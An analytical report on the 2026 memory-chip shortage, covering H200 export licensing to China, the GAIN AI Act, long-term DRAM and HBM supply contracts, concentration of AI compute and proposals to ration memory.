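Exporting the 700,000 finished H200s would not take memory away from other accelerators, because nobody can remove and reuse the memory in a finished package. The other 1.3 million would need about 183 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for roughly 640,000 B300s. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $14 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $2.6 billion, about a tenth of what Nvidia spent on HBM in 2025. Moolenaar was right that an order of this size would take a noticeable amount of memory away from other accelerators, and Nvidia's reply is believable only if BIS approved far fewer than 2 million H200s.

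China would gain more memory bandwidth from the exchange than American buyers would lose. Two H200s have 20% more bandwidth than a B300 because the same memory dies are divided among more stacks, each with its own connections. The two H200s would be at least as good for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating answers for a single user. The B300 does more arithmetic, especially on 4-bit numbers, and is the better chip for most other purposes.

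The exchange is less exact in practice because the stacks contain different numbers of dies. A manufacturer can't take a finished 8-high stack apart and add its dies to a 12-high one. It also can't easily switch the dies shortly before stacking. Both kinds of stack are equally tall, so the dies in a 12-high one have to be thinner, and the manufacturer sets their thickness when it grinds the wafer. If Nvidia cancels an order, this therefore frees memory for the B300 only some months later.

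Stacks with more dies also fail more often. At the illustrative 99% success rate per layer used earlier, the manufacturer needs to start with about 104 dies to supply two H200s and 108 to supply one B300. The dies for 100 H200s would then supply 48 B300s instead of 50. The difference would be larger for a company that has trouble with 12-high stacks, and such a company might reasonably prefer to keep making 8-high ones for China.

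Some American customers could use the shorter stacks as they are. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has eight 8-high stacks, so the memory for four H200s could go into three B200s. Rubin can't use HBM3E, so as American buyers move to Rubin, an H200 for China competes with their orders mainly for DRAM wafers, which a manufacturer can use for either generation of memory. Huang's point about HBM4 doesn't account for this, because being the only buyer of HBM4 doesn't help Nvidia get more of it if the wafers have gone into something else.

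### Whether the rule covers memory

The promise about foundry capacity probably doesn't cover memory. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design the DRAM they make, so people in the chip industry wouldn't normally call their memory factories foundries.

An exporter could safely rely on the rule's narrower wording, though there is some room to argue for a broader reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes dense DRAM in its definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits", so it regards some memory as advanced. Its press release on the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), also says that exports must not reduce the "semiconductor production capacity" available to American customers, a phrase that would include memory factories, but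 a press release doesn't change the text of a regulation.

The narrower wording covers the parts that Nvidia could most easily obtain. The H200 uses 5 nm logic and CoWoS-S packaging, which are both easier to get than their newer equivalents, whereas its HBM3E memory was sold out. Nvidia might well be able to make more H200s without taking logic or packaging from an American customer. A strict official could object that TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, and that H200 orders keep those lines in use.

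The condition against delaying American customers' orders covers memory shortages indirectly, because it applies whatever causes the delay. If Nvidia puts HBM3E into H200s for China and a B300 for Microsoft arrives later as a result, the export breaks the condition, just as it would if the missing part were a logic die.

But the text refers to orders for the applicant's own products. If Nvidia outbids AMD for HBM and an American customer waits longer for an AMD accelerator, that delay apparently doesn't count. Only the foundry promise protects American users regardless of supplier, and it doesn't cover memory. The gap in the rule is therefore narrower than Moolenaar's letter might suggest. The rule stops Nvidia from taking memory from its own American customers to serve China, but not from other suppliers' American customers. BIS could close the gap by adding "or memory" after "foundry".

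### Who could check the certificate

BIS writes that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't describe any. The independent laboratory's job is to confirm a chip's speed and memory, so it doesn't check the claims about supply.

Morgan Lewis advises exporters to collect production forecasts, factory utilisation figures and written assurances from their manufacturers, and expects BIS to examine them closely. These documents would show what Nvidia and TSMC planned, but they wouldn't settle whether an American customer would have received a B300 sooner if Nvidia had made fewer H200s, which nobody can observe. The best evidence would be Nvidia's order book and its contracts with the memory makers, neither of which is public.

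Even Nvidia's own statements about supply have conflicted. In 2025 Huang told investors that people in the industry were saying H100s and H200s were sold out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out* reports that the company then said it had plenty of both. Huang may have meant that cloud companies had rented out all of theirs, in which case Nvidia could still have had more to sell. An official at BIS would have to decide whether "sufficient supply" refers to the chips Nvidia has to sell or the chips cloud companies have to rent out.

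The agency also has little spare capacity. According to Legis1, in July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and asked Congress for another $215 million, which would bring the budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 enforcement officers. The same month, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) gave a more flattering account, saying that licences had been easy to get under earlier administrations. More officers would help against smuggling, but checking a claim about HBM takes people who understand memory contracts. For that, BIS might do better to ask Micron or let American customers report delays.

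### The GAIN AI Act

The idea of putting American buyers first came from a bill that Congress had rejected a month earlier. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, had as its main sponsors the Republican senator Jim Banks and Warren. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* summarises what a company would have had to certify before it could export an advanced chip under the bill:

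- It had given American buyers the right of first refusal.
- It had no backlog of American orders and didn't expect the export to create one.
- It wasn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.
- The foreign buyer wouldn't use the chips to compete with American companies outside its own country.

Supporters argued that start-ups and universities were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to Chinese technology giants. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter about possible H200 sales, in which senators wrote that Chinese demand would directly reduce the supply of chips to start-ups, universities and national laboratories.

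Nvidia said the bill would "solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition in every industry that uses ordinary computing chips. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called the bill in effect a price control and cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that export controls had cut the market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion. Other opponents feared that foreign customers would turn to Chinese chips if they were always served last.

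Some of these objections are weak. The bill would have stopped Nvidia from offering foreign buyers better terms than Americans, but it would not have limited Nvidia's prices. The $130 billion figure is the fall in share prices over the 20 days after earlier controls, which is weak evidence of how a rule that sends the same chips to a different buyer would affect Nvidia. During a shortage, Nvidia would lose few sales by serving Americans first. The risk that foreign customers leave for good is more serious, although it is smaller when the Chinese alternative is also short of HBM.

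A better objection is that first refusal helps whoever can pay. The right to buy an H200 at the market price is of little use to a university that can't afford one, and a hyperscaler could take every chip on offer. The bill would have moved chips from Chinese companies to American ones, but not necessarily to the small buyers its supporters mentioned.

A right of first refusal also works badly for memory, because American customers might turn down H200s in favour of B300s, and the H200s could then go to China with HBM3E that the B300s needed. Whether the bill would have stopped this depends on whether its ban on backlogs covered all of a company's chips or only the model for export. The January rule expressly covers all of them, so it may be stricter in that respect. The bill would have been harder to ignore, because American buyers would have received an actual offer rather than having to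 trust Nvidia's account of its order book.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. In the House, Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a similar measure, but it never reached a vote. The final law left the provision out. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led with support from the White House. During that campaign, Huang told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (The Japan News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race*, 2025). When Huang said something similar to senators in December 2026, Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill with that aim.

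Banks and other members of Congress have since moved from proposing first refusal to proposing a ban. Their AI Overwatch Act would require licences for chips above one performance threshold and prohibit exports to China above a higher one. It would also let Congress block individual licences. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put a version in the next defence bill that would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. It had not yet become law. The ban would start with Blackwell, so exports of H200s and the memory in them would still depend on licences.

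### How many H200s went to China

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Warren had predicted in January that BIS would not approve "a single license" if it applied the rule in good faith. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba 75,000. The approved total includes AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped" and that the approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, so the earliest may predate the rule.

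The approved number was about a quarter of what companies had asked for, but there is no sign that memory was the reason. It is not much larger than Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025. Even if every approved chip had been an H200, Nvidia would have had to make only about 180,000 more, using enough memory for 88,000 B300s. At that scale, Nvidia's answer to Moolenaar was close to the truth. This assumes that Nvidia saved its whole stock for China, but it could have sold those chips to American buyers who were waiting for any accelerator.

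Very few of the approved chips reached their buyers:

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to October 2026 | about 90,000, if each cost $27,000 |
| Deliveries to several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it would send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February and add production capacity later (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). In March Huang said that the company had licences and orders and was restarting production (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026). By May ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s, but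 Nvidia had delivered none. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had gone to China (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

The main obstacle was the Chinese government. In January it had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but by May the companies had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing was reluctant because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips and worried that the Americans might tamper with H200s on their way through the United States. Routing the chips through the United States, which lets Washington collect its 25%, therefore made them harder to sell.

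China's main planning agency eventually began approving purchases one at a time. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Officials wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips.

Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. By the end of October, while the stockpile sat nearby in Hong Kong, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 per chip.

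The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain as much memory as about 290,000 B300s. Nvidia had probably built most of them before the rule, so American customers didn't lose 290,000 B300s because of it. The sales and the stockpile add up to roughly the 700,000 chips Nvidia had at the end of 2025, which suggests that it made few new ones for China after all. This check is rough because the price is an assumption and Nvidia also sells H200s elsewhere. Still, a very large amount of HBM is sitting unused during the worst memory shortage in the industry's history.

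Nvidia stopped the shipments in November. On the 17th Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the previous quarter. It was no longer shipping them and expected no more such revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's limits are the most likely explanation. Pressure from Washington may have contributed, since the Trump administration had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of rented accelerators the day before Kress spoke.

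Chinese companies have turned to hardware that falls outside the January rule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA. The card is slow enough to comply with the export limits, so Nvidia presumably doesn't have to certify anything about US supply before selling it. If each card has at least as much memory as an RTX 5090 (32 GB), the order will use at least 96 million GB, compared with 124 million GB for 879,868 H200s.

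## Long-term contracts and who gets computing power, October 2025 to late 2026

Large buyers now reserve memory years before it is made. An early sign was the announcement on 1 October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix would supply Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the two manufacturers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month".

The companies had signed only letters of intent, which normally don't oblige anyone to buy or sell, and OpenAI's announcement gives no price, delivery date or purchase commitment. A senior adviser to South Korea's president said that OpenAI wanted the wafers in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI taps South Korea's Samsung, SK Hynix for Stargate AI chips* (2025). Press reports soon described the target as consumption, however. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40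 percent of global DRAM* compared it with world capacity of a little over 2 million wafers a month, and later accounts often say that OpenAI has bought or is using 40% of the world's DRAM.

Samsung and SK Hynix could not have met OpenAI's target in 2026 without abandoning most of their other customers. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) puts Samsung's capacity at about 680,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and SK Hynix's at 620,000, so the target would have taken 69% of their combined capacity.

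The one sizeable OpenAI order that the press has reported is far smaller. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of 12-high HBM4 in the second half of 2026. That is 100 million gigabytes, or about 2.8 million stacks of 36 GB. Burch's estimates imply that a wafer yields roughly 1,280 GB of HBM. The order would then need about 13,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of 900,000. (OpenAI also uses a great deal of memory that Nvidia and the cloud companies buy, so this isn't its whole consumption.)

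By late 2026 there was still no sign of a firm contract for the rest. In September an OpenAI spokesperson referred to "the LOI announced last October" and said the company had nothing new to announce, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives and the chairman of SK Group in November, but nobody announced a memory deal (TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* (2026)).

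The letters may still have raised prices by giving other buyers a reason to order early. Burch reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Hyperscalers were setting their 2026 budgets in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop OpenAI caused.

Burch also suggests that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs, so that people can't run models on their own devices. Burch estimates that 10 gigawatts of Stargate data centres would need about 3 million wafers, against 10.8 million a year under the letters. (Burch's own inputs, 3 million server boards at half a wafer each, give only 1.5 million.) But this argument treats the letters as a purchase, when OpenAI hasn't bought the memory that makes up the supposed surplus.

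### What the contracts require

Memory customers also signed long-term agreements during the 2017 shortage, but an industry source quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pricing, profit and cycles* called them "even less binding than memorandums of understanding". Customers now sign agreements lasting up to five years. They pay 25% to 30% of the purchase cost in advance or share the cost of a new factory, according to a Citi analyst quoted in *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

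Even such an offer may not be enough. The same report includes a fund manager's account of a conversation with Elon Musk about memory for Tesla. Musk had reportedly offered Samsung a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories, and Samsung's chairman replied each time that everyone else was offering the same. The account is second-hand and Samsung declined to comment, but it fits the earlier offers to pay for production lines at SK Hynix.

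The three manufacturers have disclosed different parts of their terms:

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 5 with data-centre customers by July 2026, 5 more nearly complete | 14 by October 2026, up from 10 in July | 16 by June 2026 |
| Output covered | Plans 60–70% of capacity | Over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | About 20% of DRAM volume from 2026 to 2030, as of June |
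| Usual term | 5 years, with yearly extensions | 5 years | 5 years, or 3 for carmakers' suppliers |
| Price | Minimum price in some contracts | Follows the market | Follows the market between a minimum and a maximum |
| Money in advance | Deposits, about a quarter received by July | Deposits in some contracts | $32 billion in commitments by September, mostly cash |

Samsung's contract terms and some of SK Hynix's come from The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*. Many of Micron's come from its *MU 3Q26 transcript* (2026).

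In October SK Hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. This includes volumes customers were still negotiating, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The signed contracts cover a little over half of capacity for two years. SK Hynix says the talks reflect real purchasing plans, which may well be true, but a customer can still leave a negotiation without penalty.

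Micron has disclosed the most about its customers' financial commitments. Customers had committed $22 billion by June, about $18 billion of it in cash and the rest in letters of credit, which are bank guarantees (S&P Global, 2026). By the end of September the total was $32 billion, backing about $150 billion of contracted revenue (Rooprai, in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*). The commitments were therefore 21% of contracted revenue, a little below the Citi range.

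According to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), Micron repays the deposits on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract. These "prepayments" are in effect loans from customers, which Micron can spend as it likes in the meantime.

### When a customer would walk away

Micron's contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer owes money for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the chips. In practice a big customer might break the contract and dare the supplier to sue. If all it lost was the deposit, it would gain by leaving when

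(minimum price − market price) × gigabytes still to buy > deposit not yet returned

Suppose a customer has agreed to buy 100 million GB from Micron at no less than $10 each and has deposited $300 million. If the market price falls to $8, buying elsewhere would save the customer $200 million, which is less than the deposit it would lose, so it stays. It gains by leaving only if the price falls below $7. If Micron returns the deposit late in the contract, leaving becomes harder to justify over time, because the customer would lose more for each GB it has left to buy. With 50 million GB left to buy and $200 million still on deposit, the customer gains by leaving only if the price falls below $6.

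Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026) reports a more detailed estimate by Goldman Sachs. If customers pay 30% in advance, ordinary DRAM prices over the next two years would have to be 32% to 51% below the bank's forecast before Samsung's customers gained by leaving their contracts, and 38% to 54% below it before SK Hynix's customers did.

Falls of that size are quite possible in this industry. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot warns in The Spokesman-Review's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle* that customers may renegotiate or abandon the contracts once supply is no longer tight. Renegotiation seems much more likely than a lawsuit, since the manufacturers will want the same customers' next orders. Pressure to renegotiate may come fairly soon. BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to nearly balance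 by mid-2027, although Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026.

### Buyers without a contract

A long-term contract protects its holder by passing the risk of a shortfall to the manufacturer's other customers. Suppose a manufacturer expects to make 100 units of memory and has promised 60 of them under contract. If it makes only 90, the other customers get 30 instead of 40, so a 10% fall in output cuts their supply by 25%.

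Small companies have had trouble even with orders they thought were firm. W5 Technologies, an Arizona maker of military communications equipment, ordered servers months ahead, according to the Wall Street Journal report. In late May 2026 the supplier said the servers were on their way, but days later it said it had sent them to a "more important order". Memory suppliers pulled out of their agreements with Framework, a small computer maker, after customers had already ordered its PCs. Another company found a batch of memory in China but took five days to approve the payment, by which time the price had risen 50%. A university that has to invite competing bids would have the same problem with delays, and probably a worse one.

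A buyer's size matters, but so do predictable demand and cash for a deposit. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with smaller customers in the car industry, and Micron (2026) later announced more with car-industry suppliers including Denso, Hyundai Mobis and Qualcomm. Car suppliers know roughly how many parts they will need for a model that sells for years, whereas an AI start-up usually can't predict what it will need in 2030 and has no spare cash for a deposit.

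Clubic reports that SK Hynix now sees demand from governments building their own AI infrastructure, while CSIS lists governments among the buyers less able to absorb higher prices. Governments can also try to direct memory to particular users by law. According to South Korean media, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have asked Samsung and SK Hynix for long-term supplies of server memory, in some cases until 2035. The American limits on HBM don't cover ordinary server DRAM.

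### What it costs to rent an accelerator

Most small firms and research groups rent finished accelerators from cloud companies rather than buying memory for accelerators themselves. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Eight H100s for a year would have cost about $119,000 at the old price and $165,000 at the new one. At the new price, a research group with a fixed grant of $119,000 could rent fewer than six.

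Waiting times are harder to measure. SemiAnalysis found that capacity rented by the hour without a long commitment had sold out for every type of accelerator, and that customers who had some were refusing to give it up, so a new buyer has no delivery date. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

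Anthropic had to use the short-term market too. According to the filing for its planned share listing, it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Its total computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion, so short-term capacity may have accounted for about half. The company blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on the short-term spending, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026)).

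The loss somewhat overstates the damage, because the quarter also included a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which presumably excludes the charge, fell from 19% to 15%. That is a real cost, but a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can bear it, while a university can't raise its prices or sell shares to pay for the same accelerators.

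Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near future. It has also committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, roughly half of it due before December 2030. Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon are the largest suppliers. Anthropic reserves capacity from cloud and chip companies through long-term contracts, and some of those companies reserve memory from manufacturers in the same way.

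AI companies have passed some of the effects of the shortage on to their customers, including small firms that use AI only through these companies' services. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, citing tight computing supply, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*. OpenAI began charging by the token for its coding tool Codex that month.

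The evidence is weakest for public research computing. CSIS says that universities will have less access to compute, but gives no figures. Ordinary research servers have certainly become more expensive. Burch estimates that DRAM made up nearly half the hardware cost of a server without accelerators in early 2026. If DRAM prices doubled from that level, a fixed budget would buy about a third fewer servers. Groups that can't afford to rent computing power may use graphics cards instead, but their prices have risen too.

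### Who has the compute

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It adds up the top 8-bit speed of every accelerator and divides the total by that of one H100, so memory doesn't affect the figure. The table uses the December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were probably running worldwide at the time.

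| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** |

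The world total of 16 million is based on new accelerators going into service three months after sale. If they took six months, the total would be about 12 million, and the five developers would have 51% of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers probably had less than half. The rest went to other AI developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

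Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5% (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so many of the accelerators in the table belong to hyperscalers.

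### Does scarcity concentrate compute?

CSIS argues that the memory shortage risks widening the gap between large technology companies and smaller firms, universities and governments, because the large companies can pay more for memory and secure it with multi-year contracts.

The timing doesn't fit this argument well, at least for memory. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and packaging was a tighter limit than memory for most of that period. DRAM prices began to rise sharply only in the last few months. Epoch AI's ownership and use estimates stop in December 2025, before most of the new memory contracts could have had any effect.

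Even the compute in use in 2026 mostly results from earlier decisions. If Anthropic books 12 to 18 months ahead, it arranged most of the capacity it used in September 2026 between March and September 2025, before OpenAI signed its letters. In 2026, the memory shortage could affect such a company mainly by delaying deliveries and raising the price of extra capacity. Its effect on who holds compute should be larger in 2027 and 2028, when contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity.

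Differences in spending would concentrate computing power even without a shortage. The hyperscalers are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no university could match that even if memory returned to its 2024 price. The shortage widens their advantage because it raises prices and favors buyers who can pay years in advance.

Big companies also have an advantage in securing electricity and buildings. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and few buyers can find sites and grid connections on a similar scale. SK Hynix acknowledges that power shortages and construction delays may hold up some of its customers' projects. More HBM wouldn't produce more compute in those cases, though cloud companies told TSMC in January that silicon was a tighter limit than power.

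These causes can't be separated by looking at rents. An H100 that was already in a data centre in October 2025 needs no new HBM, and its rent rose because more people wanted it and couldn't get newer accelerators. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason rents rose about 30% in 2026. SemiAnalysis also attributes the rise to new demand, which it says has raised prices for everything from DRAM to gas turbines.

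A projection by Epoch AI helps to show where memory might matter. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After *t* years,

their share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

which is 36% after two years and about 84% after five. Now suppose that a lack of memory holds the world's growth to 2.5 times a year, but contracts protect the two companies and they still quadruple. Their share after two years is 51%. If the shortage slowed everyone in the same proportion, it would stay at 36%. Scarcity by itself therefore doesn't concentrate compute. It does so when some buyers have first call on what the industry makes, and long-term contracts give them exactly that.

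High rents can also move existing compute to the companies with the most revenue. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was equal to about half of xAI's compute in December 2025 and a quarter of Anthropic's. The deal moved compute from the smallest of the five leading developers to a larger one without requiring any new memory.

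The shortage has probably strengthened the biggest buyers' position since late 2025. The evidence is good for ordinary memory and servers, where small companies have lost orders to large ones, but much weaker for accelerators. Most of the concentration in the 2025 figures came from money and earlier contracts.

### Do the contracts pay for new supply?

Manufacturers answer the complaint about concentration by saying that long contracts let them build factories. SK Hynix says its agreements and talks with customers support its new factories, including the one in Yongin, and that it will add equipment in line with confirmed demand (The Korea Herald's *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter*). If so, buyers without contracts will benefit later from factories that the big customers made possible.

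As a literal claim about money, this is unconvincing for SK Hynix, which doesn't need its customers' deposits to pay for a factory. The company plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Part of the 100 trillion comes from selling a stake in another company, but SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter alone was more than twice the year's planned investment.

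A much stronger argument is that long-term contracts reduce the manufacturer's risk. Micron lost $5.3 billion in 2023, when demand collapsed after the pandemic, and after such a loss a manufacturer will hesitate to build for customers who may disappear. A binding order makes the decision easier. In September, Micron reported the larger customer commitments and said in the same statement that it would invest more in the coming year than it had planned. This doesn't prove that the commitments caused the increase, since record prices alone would be a reason to build. Cleanrooms also take years to build, however many contracts a company has signed.

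Whether buyers without long-term contracts gain from new DRAM capacity depends on how much of the added output is already promised. The research firm Counterpoint expects capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. Industry experts estimate that long-term agreements covered 40% to 50% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's shipments in mid-2026. At 45%, other buyers get 55 of every 100 units. If output grows to 150 units, they would still get about 55 with 63% under contract. At the 60% to 70% Samsung plans to commit, they would get between 45 and 60 units, or from 18% less than now to 9% more. At about half, the share SK Hynix says it will keep, they would get about 75.

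## Proposals to ration, expand or import memory, mid-2026

By the spring of 2026, companies without long-term contracts were asking the US government to help them get memory. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 14 April that carmakers in his state were warning of plant stoppages as early as May. He asked the Commerce Department to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix so that American carmakers get all the memory they need. He didn't ask for export limits in the letter, although his office headlined its release *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026).

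Nine trade associations sent NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) on 3 June. Their members are mostly cable and telecoms companies, medical-device makers, carmakers and retailers, although CSIS describes the associations as representing consumer electronics. Their seven requests include faster factory building in the United States and allied countries, quicker approval for redesigned products and closer monitoring of the market. They also want the government to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market", which comes close to rationing, but they don't say how the government should do this.

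By early December there was no public sign that the government had ordered anyone to supply memory to particular buyers. It had focused on pressing foreign manufacturers to build in the United States and discouraging Apple from buying Chinese memory.

### Steering existing output toward particular buyers

The strongest legal power is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which expires unless Congress renews it. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before all others, and the priority extends to their suppliers. W5 Technologies, the military-equipment maker whose servers went to a "more important order", might have used that priority to keep its place in the queue if it was working on a defence contract.

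Using the act to help carmakers would be much harder. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. A shortage of memory for cars wouldn't meet that test by itself.

Nearly all memory also comes from factories outside the United States. CSIS says that Micron makes less than 2% of its memory there, and that Samsung and SK Hynix make none. The Commerce Department used the same figure in 2024 for the US share of the world's advanced memory production, so CSIS may have confused the two. In either case, an export ban like the one in Moreno's headline would keep very little memory in the country. To redirect Korean output, the US government would have to persuade the South Korean government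 or threaten the companies with something like tariffs.

AEI, another Washington think tank, points to milder tools, including the supply-chain authorities that the Commerce Department set up during the pandemic. In 2021 the department asked chip companies to volunteer information about their inventories and orders. A similar survey now could show how much of the demand for memory comes from hoarding, without taking memory away from anyone.

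Who would lose from an allocation order depends on whether it overrides private contracts. Suppose that 60% of output is under long-term contract and the government gives carmakers an extra 2% of the total. If manufacturers can spread the cut across all other buyers, each loses about 2% of its supply. If they must honour their contracts, buyers without contracts, the small companies that most need help, lose about 5%. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to obey an order, but a Korean court might not accept that defence.

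Taking the memory from AI instead would hurt accelerator production. If HBM uses 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers, moving one of those 20 to ordinary DRAM cuts HBM output by 5% and raises the output of all other DRAM by only 1.25%. If HBM is what limits accelerator production, the country loses 5% of its new accelerators, while the supply of laptop and phone memory barely improves. Carmakers might not benefit even then, because they mostly use older types of memory. An administration that wants more AI data centres is unlikely to choose this.

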